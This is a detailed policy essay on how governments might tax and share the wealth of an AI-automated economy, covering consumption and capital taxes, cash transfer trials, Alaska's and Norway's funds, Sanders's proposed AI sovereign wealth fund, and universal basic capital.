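As long as people still consume most of what the economy produces, Korinek and Lockwood favour a tax on consumption, such as the value-added tax (VAT) that many countries already collect. They show that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth. With a 50% tax, goods priced at $1 million before tax cost $1.5 million, so every existing fortune loses a third of its purchasing power. Because the rate stays the same from year to year, owners can't reduce the loss by delaying their spending, and the tax gives them no reason to save less.

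A tax on capital income discourages saving because it applies again every year. At a 20% annual return, $1 grows to about $38 in twenty years. A 30% tax cuts the return to 14%, and the same dollar grows to less than $14. At a 5% return, the same tax would reduce the final sum by only a quarter. The faster an automated economy could grow, the more a given tax on capital income would distort the choice between spending now and later.

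In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without labour, governments could bring consumption as close to equal as they liked by raising the consumption tax and sharing out the revenue. In practice, people would evade a very high tax or produce more at home. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all current US taxes. By the same arithmetic, adding a basic income worth 30% of mean income would push the rate above 80%.

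Poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so they pay a larger share of it in consumption tax. Giving everyone an equal payment can more than reverse this. In an example by the basic-income campaigner Santens, everyone receives $5,500, and anyone who spends less than $55,000 a year on taxed goods receives more than they pay in tax, which implies a 10% tax.

A more serious weakness is that the very rich spend little of what they earn. An owner with an income of $1 billion who spent $10 million would pay $5 million under a 50% tax on spending, or half a percent of income. The rest would become taxable only when somebody spent it. Trammell and Patel add that if a government can't credibly promise to keep the rate constant, rich people may wait for lower taxes before spending.

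### Taxing capital directly

Korinek and Lockwood expect the consumption tax to fail if most output never reaches human consumers. AI systems might use that output for their own purposes, or a few owners who already have all they want might reinvest nearly all of it. Governments would then have to tax capital. They compare this to harvesting from a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow.

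In their simplest model, which gives no weight to the AI's own interests, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. The tax applies to the capital, including the year's growth, and not to the income from it. If capital grew by 20% a year before tax, the tax would take about a quarter of the growth.

The 4% figure depends heavily on how willing people are to accept low consumption now for much higher consumption later. If they are less willing, the same model gives about 11%, or nearly two thirds of the growth. The model is therefore better as an explanation of the trade-off than as a guide to the rate.

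Trammell and Patel would tax capital heavily and progressively even while people still consumed most of the output. A flat consumption tax with equal payments would give everyone an income, but capital would still concentrate among the most persistent savers. Only a tax that takes a larger share of larger fortunes would keep ownership, and the power it brings, widely spread.

They accept that this would slow growth. Lower saving does not reduce long-run growth in rich countries today, because that growth depends mainly on new technology, but it would in a fully automated economy. Suppose capital earns 20% a year, owners save 90% of their after-tax income, and everyone else spends the whole payment. Without a tax, capital would grow by 18% a year. A 30% tax would reduce this to 12.6%, and after twenty years the economy would be about 39% as large as it would have been without the tax. People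 without capital would still be far better off than with no payment. However, from about the 35th year, a 10% tax would give them more than the 30% tax, so the best rate for people alive now may be too high for their grandchildren.

Taxing inheritances might do less damage. Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. A tax on that half gives them little reason to save less.

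Governments also have to choose between taxing wealth and taxing the income from it. A 2% wealth tax takes 40% of a 5% return but only 10% of a 20% return, so a rate that seems harsh today could be mild in a fast-growing economy. A wealth tax reaches assets that pay nothing yet, such as shares in a new company, but officials have to value them. *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss* (Small, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed shifting taxes from payrolls to capital gains in April 2026. Under most current rules, investors owe tax on a capital gain only when they sell, so they can defer it indefinitely by not selling.

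OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made a more ambitious proposal in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. He wanted the United States to tax large companies each year at 2.5% of their market value, payable in shares, and privately held land at 2.5% of its value, payable in cash. A fund would distribute the proceeds to every adult citizen. Altman estimated that after a decade of growth each adult would receive about $13,500 a year. Paying in shares would spare young companies from needing cash for the tax. But the plan has the usual weakness of a fixed wealth tax, which is that it takes a smaller share of returns as they rise, so a company with a 20% return would give up only an eighth of it.

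Mills (2025), in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, builds on Altman's idea with a tax on company shares that would start only if an index of job disruption passed a set level. This would let legislators agree on the tax before knowing whether anyone would need to pay it. The choice of index would matter because a simple count of lost jobs would miss people who kept their jobs at much lower pay.

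### Chips, robots and tokens

Many proposals would tax the most visible parts of the AI economy. Korinek and Lockwood sort these by whether the tax falls on production or on what people consume. A tax on a bakery's robots may lead it to use a more expensive method, which a tax on bread would not do. While people remain the main consumers, Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax robot services households buy, such as cleaning, but not the robots companies use. Taxes on robots and compute (the chips and data centres that run AI) would become more useful once AI systems kept much of the output for themselves.

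Growiec and colleagues find that a tax on AI services, such as a tax on tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write), could at first reduce inequality more than a general tax on capital. AI ownership is more concentrated than ownership of other capital, so the money would come from richer people on average. This advantage fades as software becomes plentiful and income shifts from its owners to the owners of chips and robots.

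The invented shares below illustrate how this would affect revenue. Both tax rates are 30%, and revenue is shown as a percentage of all income.

| Stage | Software's share of income | Revenue from token tax | Physical capital's share of income | Revenue from capital tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early automation | 5% | 1.5% | 35% | 10.5% |
| Peak of software income | 25% | 7.5% | 45% | 13.5% |
| Long after full automation | 1% | 0.3% | 99% | 29.7% |

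AI companies might also avoid a token tax by selling tokens cheaply and charging more for something else. A fixed charge per token would be harder to avoid, but as tokens became cheaper, the charge would soon exceed the price and discourage people from using AI.

A token tax would keep raising money if software kept a steady share of income, as one of Growiec and colleagues' own assumptions implies. A tax on physical capital would work whether or not software kept that share, so it is still the safer choice.

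Korinek and Lockwood are more favourable to token taxes, but they mean a tax on tokens that people buy for their own use. It would be a small part of a general consumption tax, and companies that use AI to produce other things would be exempt.

### Land, energy and other scarce things

Owners of land can't move it abroad or produce less of it, so economists have long recommended taxing it. But if Trammell is right that natural resources earn at most 5% of income, even a tax that took all of those earnings would give each person at most 5% of mean income. Officials would also have to separate the value of a field from the value of its irrigation system.

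Korinek and Lockwood extend the argument to all economic rents, meaning returns above what investors need to invest. Radio frequencies, satellite orbits, unique datasets and monopoly profits could produce rents in an AI economy, and governments could in principle tax these at close to 100% without reducing investment. In practice, rent is hard to distinguish from the reward for risk. An investor who backs ten companies, nine of which fail, may need an enormous profit from the tenth just to break even. A tax official who looked only at the tenth would mistake most of that profit for rent.

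An energy tax would be easier to collect, because utilities already meter electricity. It would also encourage companies to use more efficient chips, though this would reduce the revenue. Households would pay the tax on their heating and lighting unless the government exempted them. Growiec and colleagues expect taxes on land and energy to work much like a capital tax in a fully automated economy, since machines need both, but their model includes neither tax.

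### Keeping the payment in step with growth

Even a generous payment would soon become small relative to mean income if it stayed fixed while the economy grew quickly. If mean income doubled every two years, it would be 32 times as high after ten years, and the payment would be 1/32 of its original share of the mean. The table starts with a payment of 30% of mean income and assumes stable prices.

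| Rule | Payment after ten years, as a share of mean income |
|---|---|
| Fixed amount | 0.9% |
| Increase of 30% every year | 13% |
| Indexed to mean income | 30% |

People who received the fixed amount could still buy everything they could at the start, which might meet the sufficiency standard but not maximin. Under the second rule, the payment would lose more than half of its relative value, but this is easier to overlook because an increase of 30% a year sounds like more than enough. Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for such rules.

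Indexation ties the payment to a quantity that grows with the economy. If a capital tax funds the payment, Growiec and colleagues recommend indexing it to total capital income. This is more generous than indexing it to mean income while capital's share of income is rising. If that share rose from 40% to 80%, the payment would double relative to mean income.

The simplest design is to fix the tax rate and divide the revenue equally among everyone, so that legislators don't have to set a new amount every year. The payment would then fall whenever capital income fell, which would be hard on people with no other income. A reserve could keep payments steady through short slumps, but not through a lasting collapse in profits.

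### What cash trials have found

Researchers have tested regular cash payments in several countries, often to find out whether people would work less. In the largest recent American trial, the research group OpenResearch, which Altman helped to fund, gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people with low incomes in Texas and Illinois, and $50 a month to a randomly assigned comparison group of 2,000. The economist Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that those who received $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours less per week than the comparison group. Their labour market participation was 2 percentage points lower, and their yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 lower. Their stress fell and their access to food improved at first, but these gains did not last.

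In Germany, the association Mein Grundeinkommen paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021. They were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had low to middle incomes. Researchers compared them with 1,580 similar people who received no such payment. The results, published in 2025, showed no measurable reduction in work, and both groups worked about 40 hours a week on average. The recipients saved more and were more satisfied with their lives. But with only 122 recipients, the trial could easily have missed a reduction as small as the American one.

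Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018, and let them keep it if they found a job. They worked about six days more than other unemployed people during the main comparison period. The government changed the rules for unemployment benefits partway through, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the payment. Stanford HAI's *Universal Basic Income to Offset Job Losses Due to Automation* describes early results from a smaller two-year pilot in Stockton, California, which also appeared to reduce unemployment.

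Together, these trials are good evidence that people would not stop working as soon as they received a modest payment, but weak evidence about an economy without jobs. Recipients could find work and knew the payments would end, so they had good reason not to abandon their careers. Too few people took part to affect prices or wages, and nobody had to pay the taxes that a national scheme would need.

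The main outcome, how much people work, would also become less important. Today, when people work less, the economy produces less and the government collects less tax. If machines did nearly everything, neither effect would matter much. How people fared over decades without a job, when their friends and neighbours had none either, would matter more. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier work which found that paying people only if they work would make sense only if work had benefits that people overlooked, such as social ties or a structure for the day. A three-year trial among people who mostly have jobs can't settle whether work has such benefits.

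A newer American programme comes slightly closer. In March 2026 the Fund for Guaranteed Income began offering $1,000 a month for a year to people who had lost their jobs to AI, according to AI Coachella Valley's *First AI-Specific Cash Assistance Program Launches as UBI Debate Accelerates* (2026). The fund planned to start with 25 to 50 people. Even if the programme works well, it will mainly show how cash helps people between jobs.

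### A dividend tied to compute

Without evidence from a jobless economy, writers have turned to scenarios. The most detailed is *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit group of AI forecasters. Its main scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation to governments rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and countries later limit how many robots and how much compute companies can build. Companies bid for tradable permits to build them, and the US government pays out most of the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend".

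The dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* gives different figures for the same plan: $45,000 in 2032, $1 million in 2035 and $10 million in 2040. Under either set of figures, the payment soon exceeds what nearly anyone earns today. Most people would have to live on it, because only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary.

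Growiec and colleagues regard the permits as equivalent to a capital tax that funds an indexed basic income. The permits would be harder to evade than an ordinary capital tax, because companies would have to pay before they built anything. The usual objection to taxing capital, that it slows growth, also has less force here, because the permits are meant to slow growth for the sake of safety, limiting the economy to one doubling a year. The limit also makes the permits valuable, because companies will pay a lot for the right to build machines only if that right is scarce. If the agreement between the two countries broke down and the limit disappeared, most of the revenue would too.

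The scenario ties the dividend to compute because the prices of most other goods are expected to collapse. The dollar amounts are adjusted for this, so they are meant to reflect what people could buy, but they are still hard to interpret. An economy that doubles every year grows fourfold in two years, but the dividend in Astral Codex Ten's account grows 64-fold. Most of the increase must therefore come from permits taking a larger share of income, or from the price adjustment. And $1.6 million would not buy 64 times as much of everything. Robots could make medicines and cars very cheap, but there would be no more houses on the best beaches than before, and everyone else would also have $1.6 million to bid for them.

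The dividend also would not make its recipients owners of the robots or chips taxed to fund it. Trammell and Ho point out that any basic income gives citizens less control over capital than a public fund or shares of their own would.

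## Public funds that own shares in AI companies

Unlike a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund that held shares in AI companies would make the public a part-owner of them. In June 2026, Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and President Donald Trump both proposed that the American public should own part of the leading AI companies. Sanders wants the public to own half, while Trump has not said how much.

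### How a fund acquires shares and spends returns

Most existing funds started with income from natural resources. Texas created the first in the mid-nineteenth century to finance schools with money from sales of public land, according to Zuckerman in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* A government with a budget surplus can also buy shares on the open market. The United States runs a deficit, so it would have to borrow the money and would come out ahead only if the shares earned more than the interest on the debt. It could instead require companies to hand over shares, or persuade them to donate some.

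A fund's managers also have to decide how to vote its shares. They can vote for whatever raises the share price or pursue other aims, such as safety. A fund with 2% of a company has little influence, while one with 50% can block anything that needs a majority. A fund that held only non-voting shares would leave the voting to the other owners.

The payout rate determines whether the public keeps its share of ownership. Suppose again that capital earns 20% a year and that private owners save 90% of their income, so their wealth grows by 18% a year. A fund that pays out 5% of its value each year grows by 15%. After twenty years it is 16 times as large, but it has shrunk by 40% relative to private fortunes. With a 3% payout the relative loss would be 16%, and avoiding any loss would require a payout of 2% or less. To keep its share, a fund therefore has to save as much of its income as the richest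 families do, even though its beneficiaries may need the money now.

### Norway's spending rule

Norway set up its fund in 1990 to invest its oil revenue. The fund now holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen. Zuckerman notes that it owns over 2% of all European shares. The central bank manages the fund under rules from the finance ministry. The fund invests only abroad, spreads its money over thousands of companies and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any one company.

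The government transfers money from the fund to the national budget, where it covers roughly a quarter of spending. Since 2001 a fiscal rule has limited these transfers, on average over time, to the return the government expects after inflation. The government first estimated this return at 4% and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. A 3% transfer comes to about $11,700 per citizen each year.

The rule is only a political guideline, and parliament could abandon it in any budget, but governments of the left and right have broadly kept to it. However, Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and many other oil states have shared far less with their citizens.

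### Alaska's shrinking dividend

Alaska gave its fund stronger legal protection. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may use the principal only for income-producing investments, but the legislature can decide what happens to the earnings.

The fund has paid a yearly dividend since 1982. The state first planned to pay longer-term residents more, but the US Supreme Court struck that plan down, so all eligible residents, including children, receive the same amount. For over three decades legislators followed a formula that gave residents about half of the fund's average earnings. Then oil prices collapsed, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, cutting each resident's payment from a planned $2,050 or so to $1,022.

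A state senator and two former legislators sued. In 2017 Alaska's supreme court ruled against them, holding that the dividend, like other state spending, needs a yearly appropriation, which the governor can veto. The old formula is still in the statutes, but legislators have not followed it since. A 2018 law limits what they can draw from the fund to about 5% of its average value over five years, but does not set how much of that goes to residents. Most of the money drawn pays for public services.

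Alaska's dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but it bought more than three times as much as the 2025 one. The fund has grown to over $89 billion, according to Sanders's summary of his bill. The constitution has protected the capital, but every year the state has to weigh paying the returns to residents against funding schools and roads and keeping taxes low.

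The dividend is also a better test of permanent payments than short trials of basic income. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before 1982. The dividend had no measurable effect on the share of Alaskans with jobs, but it raised the share working part-time by about 1.8 percentage points. They argue that some people worked less, while others found jobs because residents spent their dividends locally. Local spending would create fewer jobs if machines did the work in shops.

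Alaska's dividends have also reduced poverty. Matthew Berman, an economist at the University of Alaska Anchorage, found in 2018 that they had substantially lowered poverty among rural Alaska Natives, though the effect had shrunk over time. Researchers at the same university estimated in 2016 that cutting the dividend by $1,000 would push 12,000 to 15,000 of the state's about 740,000 people below the poverty line. Nobody could live on the dividend alone, so all this evidence is about a supplement to other income.

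### Sanders's bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would require companies to pay a tax in newly issued shares until the Treasury holds 50% of each company. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more. The present owners would keep their shares, but their combined stake would fall from 100% to 50%.

The tax would apply to companies with yearly receipts above $200 million from AI data centres, computing hardware, large AI models or advanced robots. A company with other lines of business would have to split off the AI part within 90 days. Sanders's office puts the fund's value at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, which implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion in total. Investors valued OpenAI at about $850 billion at the time (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in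 $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*), so a 50% stake in it would make up only 6% of the fund. Most of the value would have to come from other companies, probably including chipmakers and the AI divisions of firms such as Google. The estimate is partly a guess, because nobody has yet valued some of these businesses separately.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares and choose as many directors as the shares allow. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists that the Senate majority leader and the House speaker draw up. One party often holds both posts, but no more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. These goals don't include high returns, and the directors could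 act against a company's financial interests to advance the goals.

The bill sets the yearly payout at 5% of the fund's value, less running costs. 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of 342 million Americans, which is consistent with the "more than $1,000" that Sanders's office promises. But payments of that size would use the whole payout, leaving nothing for the healthcare, education and housing that the fund is also meant to support. The companies would have to become about twenty times as valuable for the payment to reach $20,000.

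Raising the cash would be hard. Technology companies pay very small dividends because they reinvest their profits, as Cameron (2026) points out in *Silicon Valley Socialism*. The bill forbids any payout that would require selling shares, so Cameron is wrong to conclude that the government would have to sell shares to fund the payments and so lose its votes. The ban protects the votes but makes the cash harder to raise. If the companies paid dividends of 0.5% of their value, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 per person. For the fund to collect the full $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would receive the same amount.

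The bill also has the same weakness as Alaska's dividend. The 5% is only "authorized to be appropriated", so Congress would still have to vote for the money and decide how much to pay people directly. The shares would be less secure than Alaska's principal, since a later Congress could repeal the law and sell them.

The Senate referred the bill to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. In August, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) showed one sponsor and no further action. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass under Republican control. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, Sanders will have to introduce it again.

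### Smaller, voluntary stakes

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026. In a passage that Futurism quotes, the company suggested that the fund invest in both AI developers and the wider range of firms that use AI, and distribute the returns to citizens. It left open who would supply the first assets. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

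In July, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had proposed donating 5% of its shares if other large AI companies did the same, but Cameron cites a more recent Washington Sun report that Altman had privately denied any such plan. The investor Brad Gerstner, who campaigned for the government-backed children's investment accounts known as Trump Accounts, has also argued for a voluntary stake much smaller than the one Sanders proposed.

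Trump promised in June that stakes in AI companies would make the public "very rich" (Mitchell, 2026). Industry sources expected companies to donate stakes of 1% to 5% (Fortune, 2026). The administration had not agreed on what to do with the shares. A later Fortune article (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts. There was still no detailed plan in October, when Trump told TIME, "I might. Maybe I could do that", in an interview that Cameron quotes.

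A small stake can sound large in dollars. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion. The table applies Sanders's 5% payout to each stake and assumes the fund can raise the cash.

| Stake | Value of the shares | Yearly payout | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the companies in Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 |
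| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $35 billion | $102 |
| 2% of one $3 trillion company | $60 billion | $3 billion | $9 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $850 billion | $42.5 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |

At current valuations, none of the voluntary proposals would give people a noticeable income. They might matter if the companies grew enormously. If AI companies came to own most of the economy, a 5% stake in them would come close to Bostrom and colleagues' example of abundance, in which 5% of world output supports everyone comfortably, though only Americans would receive income from the stake.

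### A British proposal

In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), Liam Byrne, a Labour member of the British parliament, proposes that the state earn its stake through a National AI Dividend Fund. The fund would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a private company create value. Electricity is one such asset. Byrne reports that 315 more data-centre projects had applied for grid connections by July, and that firms such as Microsoft were being offered dates as late as 2033. A company might well give up some shares to be connected sooner.

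This avoids most of the legal problems with compulsory transfers, because the company gets something in return. But it also limits the fund to what the state can offer. New Statesman argues that Britain has too few AI companies of its own to even begin a debate like the American one. However, if Growiec and colleagues are right that income will eventually shift from software to hardware, a share in data centres in Britain could become worth more than a share in an AI developer. Byrne's fund would extend an existing public investor, the UK Sovereign AI Fund, but as of August 2026 it was one politician's suggestion, not government policy.

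### A state that owns what it regulates

A government that owned AI companies would profit from their growth, so it might be reluctant to regulate them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told the Miami Herald that such a government would care more about its investment than about the public interest. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that the government would have a reason never to let the companies fail.

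According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, warned that a government with direct ownership of AI could use it for mass surveillance and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. Non-voting shares would reduce this danger, but they would not give the government the influence over safety that Sanders wants.

Sanders's bill addresses the first worry by giving the commission goals other than profit and barring it from using the fund for bailouts. These provisions restrain the commissioners, but the payments would still depend on how well the companies did. A safety rule that cut the value of AI companies by 10% would cost a $7 trillion fund $700 billion and eventually reduce each person's payment by about $100 a year, so voters themselves might object to the rule.

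A milder form of this conflict already exists. The federal government takes 21% of AI companies' taxable profits, and few people conclude from this that it cannot regulate them. The objection is therefore much weaker against a 2% stake than against a 50% stake.

Norway avoids most of the problem by owning small stakes in foreign companies, which other governments regulate. Even so, its investments have influenced its ethics policy. In November 2025 parliament suspended the fund's ethical divestments while it reviewed the rules, after the finance minister warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the largest technology companies.

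### Depending on one industry

Norway uses its fund to reduce its dependence on oil. An AI fund would instead tie public payments to a single industry. Futurism criticises OpenAI's proposal for exposing people to technology's booms and busts. Sanders's office replies that the companies would bear any losses. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who had come to rely on the payments would still lose money.

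The payout rule would determine how suddenly they lost it. Sanders's bill bases the payout on the fund's average value over one year. If AI shares fell by 60% and stayed there, the yearly payment would drop from $1,020 to about $410 after a full year. Under a five-year average like Alaska's, it would still be about $900 after that first year and would fall gradually to $410.

There is a good argument for a fund that holds only AI companies, though, because it would insure workers against automation. Its shares would be worth most if AI companies succeeded in replacing workers, which is also when workers would lose most. If AI disappointed investors, the fund would pay little, but more people would still have their jobs. This works only if the fund owns the companies that end up making the profits. Competition could drive AI developers' profits towards zero while chip and robot makers prospered,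 so the broad definition in Sanders's bill is safer than stakes in a few developers.

Another article in Fortune (2026) dismissed stakes in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year as "a bailout in a blazer". That criticism would be fair if the government bought the shares. If the shares are donated, the government pays nothing unless it later rescues the companies because it owns part of them.

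### Whether Congress can take shares

Sanders's bill is written as a tax because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property, but not when it collects a tax. However, Congress must divide any "direct" tax other than an income tax among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. Property taxes are the usual example of direct taxes, while an excise on an activity does not have to be divided this way.

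The bill therefore describes its levy as an excise on "systemically important AI activity". Opponents could argue that this is only a label, because the amount due depends on a company's shares, not on how much AI it sells. They could also argue that a levy of half a company, including votes and board seats, is a seizure rather than a tax. Courts very rarely treat taxes as seizures, but this one has no close precedent. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a one-time tax on American shareholders in foreign companies without deciding whether Congress can tax wealth itself.

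Donations avoid these questions, but in June Stan found no legal mechanism for Trump's plan. Directors who gave away 5% of a company would also have to justify it to the other shareholders.

Opponents also expect compulsory transfers to deter investment, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*. Sanders's office calls the tax "one-time", and a one-time tax on existing companies would do little to discourage later investment. But the bill would also require companies to give the fund an equal number of shares whenever they issued new ones.

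Suppose a company is worth $100 million after the first transfer, with the fund and private shareholders owning $50 million each. It then raises $20 million from new investors. They will pay that much only if their shares are worth $20 million after the sale, and the fund receives the same number of shares free. The company is now worth $120 million, of which the fund owns $60 million, the new investors $20 million and the original shareholders $40 million. Raising $20 million has cost the original shareholders $10 million. They would accept this only if the investment was very profitable, so companies would prefer to borrow or reinvest profits. The rule would be especially costly for young AI companies, which depend on selling shares and pay many of their staff in shares.

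### What the companies might want in return

A company that offers the public a stake may want something in return. Zuckerman suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. Donating 5% of its shares would leave a company's existing shareholders better off if it prevented rules that would have cut the company's value by 10%, or a compulsory transfer of 50% of the shares.

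The public could still benefit from shares that a company gave for selfish reasons. The problem would be if the government promised lighter regulation, public contracts or protection from competitors in return, and such promises might never appear in writing. By October 2026 no company had made a binding offer, so there were no terms to examine. A law that set the same terms for every company would leave less room for private bargains than separate deals with the White House would.

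### What Americans told pollsters

In June 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a fund "owned by the American public". Support was 69% among a randomly chosen half of the respondents, who read that "a Senator" had proposed it, and 64% among the rest, who read that Sanders had (Verasight, *June 2026 AI Survey*, 2026). With about 840 people in each group, this difference could be chance. Among Republicans, however, support was 59% without Sanders's name and 48% with it (Verasight, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, 2026).

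The wording probably made support look firmer than it was. Respondents could only support or oppose the proposal, strongly or somewhat, and the most common answer in both groups was "somewhat support". When the same survey offered "I'm not sure" on other AI questions, a third or more of respondents chose it. The question also left out what existing shareholders would lose, who would vote the shares and how much each person might receive. The poll shows that the idea appeals to many Americans, including many Republicans, but it doesn't show how many would still support it after a campaign about those details.

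## Giving each person capital of their own

A public fund owns shares on everyone's behalf, and its managers decide how to vote them. Universal basic capital would instead put the assets in each person's own name. Noema's *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around* calls this "pre-distribution" because people would own part of the economy from the start and depend less on yearly taxes on other people's income.

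### What people would receive

The simplest grant is a share of an index fund, which holds some stock in every large company. Trump Accounts already work this way on a small scale. The US government puts $1,000 into the account of each child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money goes into funds that track the American stock market.

Donors can also give shares in a single company. In November 2026, SpaceX and its chief executive, Elon Musk, each promised one share to every active Trump Account (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts*). The gift is worth $18 billion (Berkowitz, 2026, *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*), but about $300 per child at October's share price. SpaceX will issue new shares for its half, so its other shareholders will bear part of the cost (Lin, 2026, *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share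 for 'all kids in America every year'*).

A third possibility is a right to compute. According to the newsletter writer Nicolle Weeks, OpenAI's Sam Altman has moved from favouring a basic income towards collective ownership of compute or shares. Weeks objects that nobody can pay rent with compute, though holders could presumably hire it out. A right to a fixed share of all capacity would keep its value better than a right to a fixed amount, which would be worth 97% less after five years if the price of computation halved every year.

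If capital paid out 4% a year, each person would need $500,000 to receive an income of $20,000. Providing that for all Americans would take $171 trillion, roughly the present net worth of all American households. A grant of $20,000 each would cost about $7 trillion, the size of Sanders's proposed fund, and if each grant grew by 18% a year, it would reach $500,000 in about 19 years. Grants are therefore much cheaper to make before the boom than after it, but they wouldn't support anyone who lost a job while the money was still growing.

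### How much control citizens get

Trammell and Ho distinguish the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. With a basic income, citizens can only vote for politicians, who can tax and regulate companies within their borders. A sovereign wealth fund also lets the state vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a company moves. With universal basic capital, citizens themselves vote as shareholders and receive the dividends. Charity by the rich would give citizens less control than any of these, and devices that let owners switch off their machines would give them more.

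Trammell and Ho concede that control has several dimensions. A democratically run fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more say over companies than millions of separate small holdings. If citizens were granted shares in index funds, the funds' managers would normally cast the votes. The three largest managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 leading listed companies, according to research cited in Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Unless managers had to pass those votes on to citizens, the grants would provide citizens with dividends while giving a few asset managers more power.

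Wide ownership might also change how companies behave. Eldar and Van Loo (2025) argue that managers may offer fairer prices and wages if customers and workers own the shares, to the extent that managers care about their owners' interests. If a monopoly overcharges each customer by $100 a year, customers who own the whole company in equal parts get the $100 back as profit and have no reason to want the high price. But if customers together own only a tenth of the company, each gets back $10 and loses $90, and they may also lack the votes to lower the price.

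### Why not give people cash to invest?

People could use a basic income to buy bonds, non-voting shares, slightly more expensive voting shares, or a family farm. Anyone who trusted the state to keep paying could buy no assets. Trammell and Ho compare the choice between giving people capital and giving them income to the old argument over whether to give poor people food stamps or money. They think the advantages of freedom are obvious, but offer three reasons that might outweigh them.

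People may save too little or invest badly, partly because they are used to being able to work for a living. If they sell their shares, ownership may also become concentrated, which may harm people who took no part in the sale. Trammell and Ho imagine a world of self-replicating drones in which the richest could turn their wealth into political power. A single seller has little reason to consider this harm. If a buyer offers 100 million small shareholders 5% above the market price, each of them gains by accepting, and one refusal would hardly affect who ends up in control.

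The remaining reason is economies of scale. Large investors can buy into private companies that small savers can't reach, and they can coordinate their votes more easily. But this is mainly an argument for a public fund, as Trammell and Ho partly acknowledge when they suggest that managing small fortunes might become a natural monopoly. The case for personal holdings depends on the other two reasons, which are also reasons to restrict sales, because someone who would have spent the cash can sell the shares and spend the proceeds.

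### Why the holdings might have to be unsaleable

Suppose all income comes from capital, and the government moves 30% of all capital into equal personal holdings. This divides income exactly as a 30% tax with equal payments would, but it also changes who owns the capital. Growiec and colleagues find that universal basic capital is the only policy in their survey that reduces inequality in ownership. If all capital were held equally, the result would be what the writer Aaron Bastani calls "fully automated luxury communism".

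Growiec and colleagues also find that capital grants need no indexation, because the holdings grow along with the capital stock. This is true only if recipients leave their capital invested. If companies earn 20% a year on their capital, pay out 2% as dividends and reinvest the rest, the holdings of recipients who spend only their dividends grow by 18% a year and keep pace. If the recipients instead sold enough shares each year to spend the full 20%, their holdings would not grow. After twenty years, their share of all capital would have fallen from 30% to about 1.5%.

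A ban on selling would prevent this by making people save as much as the companies do, but it would also keep people's incomes low for a long time. In the example, a person with only the grant receives 3% of mean income in cash, compared with 30% under the tax. The grant would eventually overtake the tax, because the tax slows growth and the grant doesn't, but this would take about 49 years at the saving rates used earlier for the tax. Companies could pay larger dividends, but growth would then be slower.

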